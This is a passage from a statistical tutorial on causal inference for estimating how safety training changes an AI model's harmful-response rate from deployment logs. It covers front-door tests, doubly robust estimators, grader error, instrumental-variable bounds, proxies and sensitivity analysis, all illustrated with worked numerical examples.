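Σₜ P(t | z) P(y | z, t, m)

must have the same value for every wave z.

Suppose that all refusals are alike, as in the original harm example, and that both waves have the same even mix of casual and determined users as in that example. Casual users attempt harm after 10% of refusals, and determined users after 50%. The early wave has been offered the new version, and 20% of its casual users and 80% of its determined users have accepted. In the late wave, the only users with the new version are the 40% of determined users who signed up for early access.

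| After a refusal | Late wave | Early wave |
|---|---|---|
| Users with the new version | 20% | 50% |
| Attempt rate, old version | 25% | 18% |
| Attempt rate, new version | 50% | 42% |
| Average, weighted by the shares of users | 30% | 30% |

The waves differ in every row except the last, where the constraint holds because 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% and 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 42% both equal 30%. If the new version's name annoyed users and raised their attempt rate by 10 percentage points, the averages would become 32% and 35%. The constraint would then fail, and we could detect the arrow T → Y from the data.

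Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022), in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*, prove that under certain conditions a distribution that satisfies this constraint must come from a graph in which T shares no district with its children, so that the effect is identified. Their conditions are:

- M lies on a causal path from T to Y.
- T does not cause Z.
- Z is associated with T, and also with Y given T and M.
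- No constraint holds by coincidence, for example because two causal paths happen to cancel.

Faithfulness, the last condition, is the hardest to defend. If early users were slightly less prone to attempt harm for some other reason, that difference could hide the effect of the version's name.

The test can fail because the version affects the outcome directly, because a hidden cause links the response to the version or the outcome, or because the wave itself is related to the outcome. The wave may be related to the outcome if, for example, a company releases by country and users behave differently across countries. In that case the constraint fails even though the effect may still be identified. The test is therefore most informative when the company forms waves by something unrelated to behaviour, such as account number. Such a wave can also serve as an instrument when the effect is not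 identified. The test needs both versions in each wave, so it does not work if everyone in the early wave has the new version and nobody else does.

When contexts vary, the constraint is that Σₜ P(t | z, x) P(y | z, t, x, m) must not depend on z within each context. This requires that what users ask does not differ between waves.

Common regression models for P(t | z) and P(y | z, t, m) can make the sum constant in z only in special cases. An analyst who tests the constraint by fitting them would therefore reject it with enough data, even if it were true. Statisticians call this the g-null paradox. Bhattacharya and Nabi avoid it by weighting. In the example, the old version refuses 30% of the time and the new one 70%, so the analyst weights each refusal by 1/0.3 if it came from the old version and by 1/0.7 if it came from the new one. The raw attempt rates after a refusal, 34.2% in the late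 wave and 34.8% in the early one, both become 30%. The analyst can then use an ordinary test on the weighted data to check whether the wave still predicts the outcome.

Their simulations used 200 to 20,000 observations. As samples grew, the tests soon accepted at least about 95% of the datasets that satisfied the constraint, and wrongly accepted fewer of those that violated it. With 5,000 observations, the effect estimates had an average bias of 0.04 when the test had correctly accepted the graph and 0.28 when it had wrongly accepted it. These simulations used four-variable graphs with no text, so a log with long contexts would probably need far more data. *Toward a Semiparametric Efficiency Theory under Equality Constraints in Nested Markov Models* (Nabi, Guo and Liu, 2026) surveys newer tests, including doubly robust ones, and shows how an analyst who trusts a single Verma constraint can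 use it to make the effect estimate more precise. The general theory for several constraints at once is still open.

### Graphs that imply no constraint

The nested Markov model of a mixed graph is the set of distributions that satisfy every independence the graph implies, both in the recorded data and after any permitted sequence of fixing. *Deriving Complete Constraints in Hidden Variable Models* (2026) notes that, for discrete variables, these independences are the only equality constraints the graph implies. Some graphs imply none, so they are compatible with any distribution of the recorded variables.

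| Graph | Equality constraints |
|---|---|
| One turn: T, X, M | None |
| Downstream outcome: T, X, M, Y | None |
| One turn with a recorded user trait W that affects M only through T and X | W independent of M given T and X |
| Z → T → M → Y, T ↔ Y | Z independent of M given T; Verma constraint |
| The same with Z → Y or M ↔ Y added | Z independent of M given T |

The first two graphs have an edge between every pair of variables, and *Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables* shows that such graphs never imply an equality constraint. The estimate of a downstream effect assumes that there is no arrow T → Y, but a log of versions, contexts, responses and outcomes provides no evidence about whether that arrow exists. To support the assumption, the company has to record another variable, such as the rollout wave, or argue from what it knows about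 the product.

A missing edge does not guarantee a constraint either. If Z also affects M directly, the graph with M ↔ Y implies no constraint, even though no edge joins Z and Y. The same paper gives a fast algorithm that checks any mixed graph for equality constraints, so an analyst can check whether a planned log would allow a test of the graph before collecting data.

Graphs with hidden variables can also imply inequalities, which limit how large certain probabilities can be at the same time. *Causal Structure Learning with Conditional and Unique Information Groups-Decomposition Inequalities* lists several kinds, including some for instruments. Data can therefore sometimes refute a graph that implies no equality constraint.

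### From formula to estimate

The simplest estimator, the plug-in, replaces each probability in the formula with an estimate. When the variables have only a few categories, these estimates are proportions from the log. With text, each estimate comes from a fitted model, and the result is reliable only if all the models are. Jung, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Estimating Identifiable Causal Effects through Double Machine Learning*, point out that flexible machine-learning models smooth their predictions to limit overfitting, and that the resulting bias carries over into the plug-in estimate of the effect.

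Weighting estimators reweight the conversations in the log to resemble those that would follow an intervention. For the adjustment formula, each conversation that version t answered gets the weight 1 / P(t | x). If the old version receives only one in 1,000 requests of some kind, each of those conversations counts 1,000 times, and a few of them can dominate the estimate. Jung and colleagues therefore assume that all the conditional probabilities are above some fixed positive number.

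*Semiparametric Inference* gives two weightings for the front-door formula. The first keeps every conversation and weights it by P(m | t*, x) / P(m | t, x), where t* is the version of interest and t is the version that answered. In the original harm example, in which all refusals are alike, the estimate for the new version gives old-version refusals a weight of 0.7 / 0.3 and old-version compliances a weight of 0.3 / 0.7. New-version conversations keep a weight of 1. The weighted attempt rate is 39%, as before. The second weighting uses only the conversations that version t* answered and models users' behaviour instead of the responses.

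A company that still has both sets of weights can compute the probability that each version assigns to a logged answer. Free text remains a problem even though most answers have some positive probability under either version, because the ratio of the two probabilities can be very large. If the new version gives each word of a 200-word answer a probability 10% higher than the old version does, the ratio for the whole answer is 1.1²⁰⁰, or about 190 million. A few conversations would then determine the result.

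Doubly robust estimators combine a prediction with a weighted correction. For the effect on the response, let g(t, x) be the predicted chance that version t responds harmfully to context x, let π(t | x) be the estimated probability that version t receives that context, and let m be 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise. The estimate of P(harmful | do(t)) is the average over all conversations of

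g(t, x) + 1[T = t] (m − g(t, x)) / π(t | x),

where 1[T = t] is 1 if version t answered and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how far the predictions miss in the conversations that version t did answer, and weights those errors to represent all traffic.

In the example with risky and ordinary requests, suppose g is a poor model that predicts the old version's raw rate, 0.298%, for every request. If π is correct, the correction adds 0.0694 × (10% − 0.298%) for risky requests and subtracts 0.9306 × 0.298% for ordinary ones. The net increase is 0.396 percentage points, which brings the estimate to the true value, 0.694%. If g is correct and π is wrong, the errors average to zero within each kind of request, and the estimate is again correct.

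*Semiparametric Inference* extends this property to every graph in which T shares no district with its children. For a deployment log, the estimate of a downstream effect is correct in large samples if the analyst correctly models either how the versions respond or how users choose versions and behave. The paper also derives a weighting estimator for any identified effect of one treatment on one outcome.

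Jung and colleagues give doubly robust estimators for any identified formula with discrete variables. Their algorithm rewrites the formula as sums, products and ratios of adjustment-like pieces, then combines the corrections for the pieces into a correction for the whole. One of their examples is the ratio found earlier for the graph W → Z → T → Y with T ↔ W ↔ Y, whose numerator and denominator are both adjustments for W. They also use cross-fitting, fitting the models on one part of the data and computing the estimate on another, so that overfitting does not bias the result.

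The bias of such estimators depends on products of the models' errors. With a million conversations, models whose errors shrink as n^(−1/4) are off by about 0.03, and the product of two such errors is about 0.001, the same order as ordinary sampling error. A plug-in estimator could be off by the full 0.03. Guo and Nabi show that one model's error can shrink more slowly than n^(−1/4) as long as another's shrinks faster. Their flexCausal package for R also includes estimators that always return a rate between 0% and 100%. Other estimators can fall outside that range when harmful responses are rare.

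All of these results assume independent observations. Conversations from the same user are not independent, so the analyst should keep each user's conversations together when splitting the data and cluster standard errors by user.

### Adjusting for text

To use a prompt in a regression, the analyst usually converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, distinguish two kinds of information that embeddings leave out: facts that are not in the text, such as who wrote it, and details in the text that the embedding loses. If the context screens off the user, leaving out facts that are not in the text does not bias the estimated effect on the response, but losing details of the text still can. For example, two prompts that differ by one word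 may have nearly the same embedding but very different chances of getting a harmful response.

An embedding can lose some information about the text and still be enough to adjust for confounding. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler, 2025) sets out three conditions of increasing strength. The weakest requires that adjusting for the embedding gives the same average outcome for each treatment as adjusting for the text. The second requires the same expected outcome for each individual text. The strongest requires that the text adds no information about the outcome once the embedding and the treatment are known. The weakest condition is enough to estimate the average effect of safety training, but estimating its effect on particular kinds of requests requires a stronger one.

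Even a sufficient embedding may have too many dimensions. Without further assumptions, the error in estimating a function of d variables from n samples shrinks only as n^(−1/(2+d)), so with 1,000 dimensions, halving the error would take 2¹⁰⁰² times as much data. Statisticians often avoid this problem by assuming that only a few variables matter or that their effects add up. Schulte and colleagues show that neither assumption is reasonable for embeddings. The network could have produced a rotated version of the same embedding with no change in its output, and a function that depends on a few coordinates before a rotation generally depends on all of them afterwards. This counts against the lasso, which selects a few variables, and against decision trees, which split on one coordinate at a time.

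Embeddings tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions, and neural networks can exploit this. But low dimension alone does not guarantee that they learn fast enough for valid confidence intervals. If the surface has 30 dimensions and the function has s derivatives, the error shrinks as n^(−s/(2s+30)), which reaches n^(−1/4) only when s is at least 15. Schulte and colleagues therefore also assume that the function is built from simpler functions of a few variables each, which lets neural networks learn it fast enough.

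More detailed adjustment also weakens overlap, because a rich embedding may predict the version almost perfectly. The two-prediction summary of Gui and Veitch suits this problem because the analyst adjusts for only two numbers per context, the predicted chance of a harmful response from the old version and from the new one. In the earlier example, these numbers would separate risky from ordinary requests, which is all the adjustment needs. The analyst can also plot how often each version received contexts at each level of predicted risk to see where overlap fails.

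### Grader error and rare rates

Harmful responses are rare, so a grader's false alarms can outnumber them. If the grader catches a share s of harmful responses and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, a true rate p is measured as s p + f (1 − p). To illustrate, we can use the true rates from the first worked example and assume the grader catches 90% of harmful responses.

| | Old version | New version | Apparent change |
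|---|---|---|---|
| True harmful-response rate | 0.694% | 0.347% | −50% |
| Flagged, with 1% false alarms for both versions | 1.62% | 1.31% | −19% |
| Flagged, with 1% false alarms for the old version and 1.5% for the new | 1.62% | 1.81% | +12% |

If the grader's error rates are the same for both versions, its errors hide most of the relative improvement, although the difference shrinks only from 0.35 to 0.31 percentage points. Unequal error rates can reverse the conclusion. They could arise if the new version explains why a request is dangerous and the grader misclassifies the explanation as dangerous content. A larger log or a doubly robust estimator doesn't correct these errors, because they are in M.

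An analyst who knows s and f for each version can compute the true rate as (flagged rate − f) / (s − f), but needs a very precise value of f. A hand check of 1,000 harmless responses that finds 10 false alarms estimates f at 1%, with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, which is nearly as large as the new version's true rate.

Having people check a random sample of the flagged responses from each version is more efficient. When f is 1%, about a quarter of the new version's flagged responses are truly harmful. This check corrects for false alarms but not for harmful responses that the grader didn't flag. Only about one in 2,800 of the new version's unflagged responses is harmful, so a random check of a few thousand would find one or two. Sampling more heavily from the unflagged responses that the grader scored as borderline, and weighting the results accordingly, can find more of them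 with the same amount of checking.

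## What to do when the effect is not identified

The estimators just described need an identifying formula, and none exists for two common kinds of log. If the company has deleted the prompts, the version and the response are joined by both an arrow and a hidden common cause, a structure called a bow arc. If users react to the version's name as well as to its answers, the version and the downstream outcome also form a bow arc. Since the ID algorithm is complete, no other method can derive a formula from the same logs and assumptions, so the analyst has to record more data, make more assumptions or report a range for the effect.

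The next table lists the options roughly from least to most demanding. Sensitivity analysis comes last because it can be combined with any of the others.

| Method | What the analyst must believe | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds without assumptions | Nothing about users or versions | A range 100 percentage points wide |
| Instrument | Something unrelated to users decides who gets an offer, and the offer matters only through the version | A narrower range, or the effect on users who accept |
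| Control series | Without the new version, two groups would have changed by the same amount | The effect on the group that switched |
| Proxies | Two recorded traces reflect the hidden user state and have no forbidden links | The average effect |
| Sensitivity analysis | Hidden confounding has some maximum strength | The strength needed to overturn a result |

### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose the log contains only the version and a harmfulness label, with half of the traffic on each version and logged harmful-response rates of 0.298% for the old version and 0.545% for the new one. The analyst knows how often the new version responded harmfully to its own users, but not how often it would have done so to the old version's users. That second rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the new version's overall rate under do(T = 1) lies between 0.27% and 50.27%. By the same reasoning,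 the old version's rate under do(T = 0) lies between 0.15% and 50.15%. The effect is therefore between −49.9 and +50.1 percentage points.

For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 percentage points wide, however large the log is. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016), which associates the approach with the economist Charles Manski, notes that the range always includes zero, so it can never show that a treatment had any effect.

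The range can still rule out some large effects when a behaviour is common. For example, logged rates of 10% and 90% give a range of −10 to +90 points. For a rare behaviour, the range is almost symmetric around zero and gives the analyst almost no information. In the worked example, the true effect is −0.35 points, so the range is nearly 300 times as wide as the effect.

Modest extra knowledge also leaves the sign of the effect undetermined. If the analyst is sure that neither version would respond harmfully to more than 2% of the other version's traffic, the range shrinks to between −0.88 and +1.12 points. To prove that harmful responses increased, the analyst would have to justify a cap below 0.25%, which is less than the old version's logged rate for its own users. No cap of this kind could prove a decrease, because the two versions' unseen rates on each other's traffic could always be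 equal.

### An offer that users can decline

A company that does not want to force users onto a version can instead offer the new version to a random subset of them. Let Z be 1 for users who receive the offer and 0 for the rest. Z is an instrument if it is unrelated to the users' hidden traits and affects the outcome only through the version they use. Randomisation guarantees the first condition. The second, called the exclusion restriction, fails if the offer itself changes behaviour, for instance because an announcement of stronger safeguards leads people to test them. Reactions to the version's name do not violate this restriction, since they are part of the version's effect. The rollout waves used earlier to test the graph can also serve as an instrument under the same two conditions.

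Users can react to an offer in four ways. Compliers use the new version only if they get the offer, always-takers use it regardless, never-takers stay with the old version, and defiers use the new version only if they do not get the offer. If there are no defiers, an assumption called monotonicity, the instrument identifies the average effect on compliers, which equals the offer's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on uptake.

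This example uses the same population as the worked example, with 94% benign and 6% adversarial users. The company offers the new version to a random half of them, and nobody else can use it. Among those offered it, 40% of benign users and 80% of adversarial users accept.

| | No offer | Declined | Accepted | All users with an offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 100% | 57.6% | 42.4% | 100% |
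| Harmful-response rate | 0.694% | 0.306% | 0.610% | 0.435% |

The offer lowered the overall harmful-response rate by 0.259 percentage points. Since 42.4% of users accepted it, the effect on those users is −0.259 / 0.424 = −0.61 percentage points. This is correct, because the old version would have responded harmfully to 1.22% of their requests. A direct comparison makes the training look like a failure, because users who accepted have twice the harmful-response rate of users who declined.

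Monotonicity holds in this design because users without an offer cannot get the new version. The effect on compliers then equals the effect on everyone who received the new version (Locher, Richardson and Stensrud, 2026, *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables*).

If users without an offer can reach the new version some other way, such as through an API, monotonicity is no longer guaranteed and has to be assumed. No experiment can check it directly, because it concerns what the same person would do both with and without an offer. A violation can give the estimate the wrong sign. Suppose 60% of users are compliers, for whom the training lowers the harmful-response rate by 1 point. Another 20% are defiers, who avoid whatever the company promotes, and the training lowers their rate by 4 points. The offer then changes the overall rate by −0.6 + 0.8 =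 +0.2 points and raises uptake by 40 points. Their ratio gives an estimated effect of +0.5 points, even though the new version is safer for both groups.

Without monotonicity, the analyst can still report the effect of the offer itself. Locher and colleagues also describe a substitute assumption, that the new version's average effect on its users is the same whether or not they received an offer. This assumption identifies that average effect.

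The instrument also narrows the range for the average effect on all users, with or without monotonicity. *Counterfactual Probabilities* (2013, first presented in 1994), by Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl, states that earlier bounds for this setting were not tight, and derives new ones from recorded quantities alone. If the offer, version and response are all yes-or-no, a user can react to the offer in four ways and the response can depend on the version in four ways, so every user belongs to one of 16 types. Randomisation gives both groups the same mix of types, and each recorded percentage is a sum of the shares of certain types. A linear program finds the smallest and largest average effects that fit the recorded percentages.

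The lower Balke-Pearl bound is the largest of eight expressions, which *Estimating Optimal Treatment Rules with an Instrumental Variable* (2020) lists. One of them is

P(harmful, T = 1 | Z = 1) + P(harmless, T = 0 | Z = 0) − 1.

In the example this expression is the largest and equals 0.259% + 99.306% − 100% = −0.435 points. The upper bound is +57.2 points, which the effect would reach only if the new version responded harmfully to every request from the users who declined it. If the data are consistent with monotonicity, also assuming it does not narrow the range.

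*Covariate-assisted bounds on causal effects with instrumental variables* (2023) shows that background variables can narrow such bounds substantially. The analyst computes the bounds within each group, such as each country, and averages them. This helps when different expressions give the tightest bound in different groups. It does not help in the example, where nobody without an offer can get the new version, because the same expression is then the tightest in every group.

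Locher and colleagues suggest asking how extreme the unknown quantity would have to be to change the conclusion. Their example is a trial of 40,373 women with very dense breast tissue, some of whom were invited to have extra MRI scans. Of the invited women, 41% had no scan. Among those who did, scanning lowered the incidence of breast cancer by 0.42 percentage points. The bounds on the average effect for all women run from −0.45 to +40.2 points, and the upper bound assumes that every woman who stayed away would have developed cancer if scanned. For the average effect to be harmful, scanning would have to multiply these women's incidence by at least 2.26. If a decision maker accepts that scanning would raise their incidence by at most 20%, the bounds narrow to −0.45 and −0.21 points, which means that scanning lowers incidence on average.

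Similarly, in the deployment example, the new version would raise harmful responses overall only if it made the rate among users who declined it about 2.5 times as high. If it would raise their rate by at most 20%, the average effect lies between −0.44 and −0.22 points. Red-teamers could examine the 20% limit because it is a claim about model behaviour, whereas a cap of 0.25% on all unseen rates would be hard to defend.

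When people can get the treatment without an offer, two quantities are unknown instead of one. Locher and colleagues' second example is a trial that offered people public health insurance. Of those with an offer, 57% did not enrol, and 13% of those without one got coverage anyway. The bounds on the effect on health care use are −28.8 and +41.6 points. Locher and colleagues then assume that never-takers and always-takers differ from compliers no more in the condition where they were not observed than in the one where they were. This assumption narrows the range to between +13.9 and +22.0 points.

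Few researchers report such ranges. Locher and colleagues cite a survey of more than 300 instrumental-variable studies in leading journals, none of which used bounds. They also warn that rare outcomes, small samples or a weak instrument can produce impossible estimates, such as a negative rate among compliers, even when every assumption holds. Analysts of harmful responses should expect this problem because such responses are usually rare.

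### Before and after, with a control series

Many companies release a new version in stages, without randomizing who is offered it. We can then use the group that still has the old version to estimate what would have happened without the release. In the earlier example, a falling trend made it hard to tell whether a switch had lowered the harmful-response rate by 0.05 or 0.10 points. If a second region had kept the old version throughout, its trend could help us tell which.

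| Harmful-response rate | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region that switched after week 3 | 0.60% | 0.55% | 0.50% | 0.40% |
| Region that kept the old version | 0.45% | 0.40% | 0.35% | 0.32% |

After the switch the rate fell by 0.10 points in the first region and by 0.03 in the second. The difference-in-differences estimate is therefore −0.07 points. It relies on parallel trends, the assumption that under the old version the average change from week 3 to week 4 would have been the same in both regions:

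E[M₄(0) − M₃(0) | switched] = E[M₄(0) − M₃(0) | kept].

Here M₄(0) is the response that the old version would have given in week 4. The regions may have very different users as long as the difference has a constant effect on the rate. The method estimates the effect in the region that switched. Locher and colleagues note that their thresholds also apply to methods like this one, so the analyst can use them to find how different the effect elsewhere would have to be to change the sign of the overall effect.

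The parallel-trends assumption depends on the scale used to measure changes. If both regions' rates would have changed by the same percentage without the switch, rather than by the same number of points, the first region's rate would have fallen to 0.457%, and the estimated effect would be −0.057 points. The earlier weeks favour assuming equal changes in points, since both rates fell by exactly 0.05 points a week. When one region's rate is many times the other's, the choice of scale can change the sign of the estimated effect.

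Data from earlier weeks cannot show whether something else changed at the moment of the switch, such as a launch campaign or a newly published jailbreak, that would bias the estimate. In the original worked example, a free-trial campaign raised the adversarial share of traffic from 2% to 10% just as the new version arrived. If a region without the campaign serves as the control, the estimate attributes the whole increase in harmful responses to the training. If the same campaign also ran in a region that kept the old version, the harmful-response rate would rise from 0.298% to 1.09% there, and from 0.298% to 0.545% in the region with the new version. Subtracting the first rise from the second gives −0.545 percentage points, the correct effect for the new mix of users.

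Adversarial users may also move to wherever the old version is still available. That would raise the control region's rate and make the training look better than it is.

An analyst can detect some of these problems with a negative control, which is an outcome that a change in users would affect but the training should not. Suppose the training did not cover requests for help getting around paywalls, and both versions always help. If 10% of benign users and 60% of adversarial users ask for this, the campaign raises the share of responses that give this help from 11% to 15%. The analyst then knows that the users have changed.

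It is hard to find a behaviour that safety training does not affect. Training a model to refuse one kind of request may make it more cautious about others, so a fall in the control behaviour could be an effect of the training. Features recorded before the model's first response, such as the language or length of a user's opening message, are safer controls if users do not adjust their messages to the model version. A negative control that stays flat is reassuring only if the suspected change in users would have affected it.

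### Two traces of the hidden user state

The paywall requests show that the user mix differs between versions, but not how much of the difference in harmful responses this explains. A second trace of the hidden user state can supply the missing information. The method is called proximal causal inference, and the traces are called proxies. Shpitser, Wood-Doughty and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2021), in *The Proximal ID Algorithm*, set out its conditions:

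- The treatment proxy Z tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know the version and the hidden user state. It may influence which version a user has.
- The outcome proxy W tells us nothing more about the version or about Z once we know the hidden user state. It may influence the outcome.
- Both proxies vary enough with the hidden user state, a requirement called completeness.

All three conditions may hold only among users with the same recorded background variables. As before, each kind of user must also have some chance of getting either version.

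In the example, let W indicate whether a user asked for help with a paywall in the month before the release. Let Z indicate whether the user signed up with a disposable email address, which 20% of benign users and 80% of adversarial users did. The log contains W, Z, the version and the harmfulness label, but not the prompts or the user type.

| | Old version, ordinary address | Old version, disposable address | New version, ordinary address | New version, disposable address |
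|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about a paywall | 10.25% | 13.77% | 11.35% | 25.38% |
| Harmful responses | 0.150% | 0.847% | 0.184% | 1.573% |

Among users of the old version, those with disposable addresses have a share of paywall requests 3.52 points higher than other users and a harmful-response rate 0.697 points higher. We assume that both gaps exist only because the two groups contain different shares of adversarial users. Dividing the second gap by the first gives 0.198 points of harmful responses for each extra point of paywall requests. The same ratio for the new version is 0.099.

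The analyst can now compare the versions at the same mix of users. Of all users in the log, 13% asked about a paywall. At that share, the old version's rate is 0.150% + 0.198 × (13 − 10.25) = 0.694%, and the new version's is 0.184% + 0.099 × (13 − 11.35) = 0.347%. These are the true rates, and the analyst did not need to know which users were adversarial to find them.

The general method replaces the straight line with a bridge function b, which solves

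P(m | t, z) = Σ_w b(m, w, t) P(w | t, z)

for every value z. The effect is then

P(m | do(t)) = Σ_w b(m, w, t) P(w).

To see why, write both sides of the first equation as averages over the hidden user state. The conditions on the proxies give

Σᵤ P(m | t, u) P(u | t, z) = Σᵤ [Σ_w b(m, w, t) P(w | u)] P(u | t, z).

Both averages use the same weights, and the weights change with z. Completeness means the averages agree for every z only if P(m | t, u) equals the bracket for each u. Averaging this equality over P(u) gives the formula for the effect. The bridge function does not have to be a probability. In the example, for a harmful response from the old version, it is −1.88% for users without a paywall request and 17.92% for users with one.

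For categorical variables, completeness requires each proxy to have at least as many categories as the hidden variable. Two yes-or-no proxies can be enough if all users are either benign or adversarial, but they can fail if there is a third type, such as security researchers, who resemble adversaries on one proxy but not the other. Shpitser and colleagues therefore suggest recording a rich set of proxies.

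Estimates can be unstable even when the proxies are valid. The calculation for the old version divides by a gap of only 3.52 points. If sampling error reduced the recorded paywall share among disposable addresses from 13.77% to 13.27%, the old version's estimated rate would rise from 0.694% to about 0.785%. Solving for the bridge function becomes even harder with many proxies. *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, 2026) avoids solving for this function and does not require the analyst to assign roles to the proxies. Its method condenses all the recorded variables, including the proxies, into a few numbers. Treated and untreated people with the same numbers are comparable, so the analyst can adjust for those numbers alone.

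Finding valid proxies is usually the harder task. A deployment log offers several candidates, each with an obvious weakness.

| Trace | Possible role | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation flags from before the release | W | The company withholds the new version from flagged accounts |
| Disposable email address | Z | A stricter filter applies to such accounts, so the address affects the response |
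| Free-trial code | Z | Trial accounts have a different system prompt |
| Average rating before the release | W, when the outcome is a rating | Dissatisfied users switch versions because of the answers they rated |
| Requests after the release on a topic the training did not cover | W | The new version discourages those requests too |

Any pair can also fail if the two traces share a cause other than the relevant hidden user state. For example, privacy-minded users may both use disposable addresses and dislike paywalls, whether or not they intend harm. *Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (2025) warns that invalid proxies generally bias the estimate. It adds that directly testing whether Z affects the outcome is often infeasible, so analysts rely on subject knowledge, which can be unreliable.

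Text is another source of proxies. Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, ask two language models whether a patient has an unrecorded condition. Each model reads a different clinical note from before the treatment, and its answer serves as one proxy. They identify four mistakes:

- Adjusting for one model's answer as if it were the true condition leaves confounding wherever the answer is wrong.
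- Text from after the treatment may reflect the treatment or the outcome.
- Two answers based on the same text share that text's quirks. In a simulation with a true effect of 1.3, separate texts gave estimates of 1.30 and 1.34, and a shared text gave 1.43 and 1.41.
- Using one model for both texts is valid in theory but gave larger biases on real clinical notes, perhaps because the model made similar predictions whatever the note contained.

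Chen and colleagues check the proxies by computing the odds ratio between them. If it is close to 1, at least one proxy probably carries no information about the hidden variable. If it is very high, the proxies probably share some other cause. They accepted values between 1 and 2. Two settings with real notes passed, and both had low bias. In one setting that failed, unrecorded lung cancer had influenced both notes. The upper limit is a matter of judgement, and passing does not prove that the proxies are valid.

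These tests used synthetic treatments and outcomes, and the notes were not messages to a chatbot. Chen and colleagues also assume that the text affects nothing except the proxies. A prompt violates this assumption because it affects the response. An analyst of a deployment log would need two separate conversations per user from before the release, neither available to the model through a memory feature. A company that deletes prompts could run the classifiers before deleting them and keep only the outputs.

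Proxies can also help when a hidden variable blocks identification in one part of a larger graph. In the proximal ID algorithm of Shpitser and colleagues, hidden variables with suitable proxies appear as separate nodes, and two-headed arrows represent the rest. The algorithm fixes variables one at a time, as the ordinary ID algorithm does, but it solves a bridge equation when a hidden variable with proxies blocks a step.

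This helps when users react to the version's name. The graph then has T → M → Y and T → Y, and the hidden user state affects both T and Y. The algorithm first fixes the response M in the ordinary way, because no hidden cause affects it, and then fixes T using the proxies. The outcome proxy may depend on the response, as long as the version affects the proxy only through the response. The treatment proxy must date from before the user got the version.

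Whether the ordinary ID algorithm succeeds depends only on the graph, but the proximal ID algorithm also needs its bridge equations to have solutions, and whether they do depends on the data. Nobody knows whether the proximal algorithm finds every effect that proxies could identify. The paper that introduced it expresses doubt that software could choose the hidden variables and proxies without human insight, and presents the algorithm mainly as a way to divide a hard problem into smaller ones that an expert can judge.

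### How strong the confounding would have to be

An analyst with no instrument, control series or proxies can still ask how much hidden confounding it would take to explain the logged difference. The new version's harmful-response rate is 1.83 times the old version's. Suppose some type of user is a times as common among the new version's users and b times as likely to get a harmful response from either version. This can inflate the ratio by a factor of at most

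a b / (a + b − 1).

The E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017, is how large a and b must be, if they are equal, for this factor to account for the whole observed ratio R. It equals R + √(R(R − 1)), which is about 3.06 for R = 1.83. If a and b are both smaller than that, confounding cannot explain the whole increase.

A small group of users may account for most harmful responses, so an E-value of 3 is not reassuring here, though it would be fairly reassuring for many other outcomes. In the worked example, adversarial users are five times as common on the new version and a hundred times as likely to get a harmful response. The largest possible bias factor is then 500 / 104, or about 4.8, so the true ratio could be as low as 0.38, which would mean the new version reduces harmful responses. With a hundredfold difference in risk, adversarial users would need to be only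 1.85 times as common on the new version to explain the entire increase.

The factor of 4.8 is the worst case, in which every user of the new version is adversarial. With the actual shares of 2% and 10%, the factor is 3.66, and dividing the logged ratio of 1.83 by it gives the true ratio of 0.5. If the shares were 0.02% and 0.1%, the factor would be only 1.08, even though a and b would be the same. Locher and colleagues mention the criticism that E-values ignore how common the hidden cause is.

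Methods based on partial R² take prevalence into account, because a very small group of users can explain little of the variation in the data. Chang, Miles and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting independence constraints for efficient estimation of bounds on causal effects*, summarise a bound of this kind from Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues:

bias² ≤ σ² ν² R²_M R²_T / (1 − R²_T).

Here R²_M is the share of the remaining variance in the response that the hidden variable explains. R²_T is the corresponding share for the treatment. For a yes-or-no treatment, it is a share of the variance of the ideal weights 1 / P(t | u). The analyst can estimate the other two terms, σ² and ν². In the example, σ² (the variance of the response within versions) is about 0.0042, and ν² is 4 because each version has half of the traffic.

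A hidden variable with shares of 1.9% for both the response and the version could account for the whole logged increase. This threshold is the robustness value. User type has shares of 4.9% for the response and 4.7% for the version. These allow a bias of up to 0.64 points, and the actual bias is 0.59 points.

| | E-value | Partial R² |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of the effect | Ratio of rates | Difference in percentage points |
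| Threshold in the example | Both ratios at 3.06 | Both shares at 1.9% |
| User type in the example | 5 and 100 | 4.7% and 4.9% |
| Prevalence of the hidden type | Ignored | Included |

The two measures lead to the same conclusion here, but partial R² is easier to misread when a behaviour is rare. Most of the variation in a rare yes-or-no outcome is chance, so even a trait that multiplies the risk by a hundred explains less than 5% of it. A hidden variable that "explains only 2%" could therefore still reverse the result. A recorded trait, such as earlier moderation flags, is a better benchmark. The analyst can compute the shares of variation it explains and ask whether the hidden user state might matter more.

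Chang and colleagues mainly address sampling error. They use a sensitivity model with a parameter γ, the log odds ratio between the outcome people would have had under the other treatment and the outcome of those who received it. The model gives an estimate of the effect for each value of γ, and bounds for a range of values. The paper shows how to estimate these more precisely if the causal graph implies that some background variables, say account age and region, are independent.

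In two simulations with 500 observations each, assuming correct independences reduced the variance of the estimates by about 20% and 32% when γ was zero. In another simulation the assumed independences were false, and at one setting the bias rose from 0.05 to 0.19. The paper recommends relying on a few well-justified independences. Assuming correct independences makes the estimated ends of a range more precise but does not narrow the true range, so it cannot reduce a width of 100 points that comes from missing information. The gain in precision matters most for small samples, such as a set of hand-graded responses.

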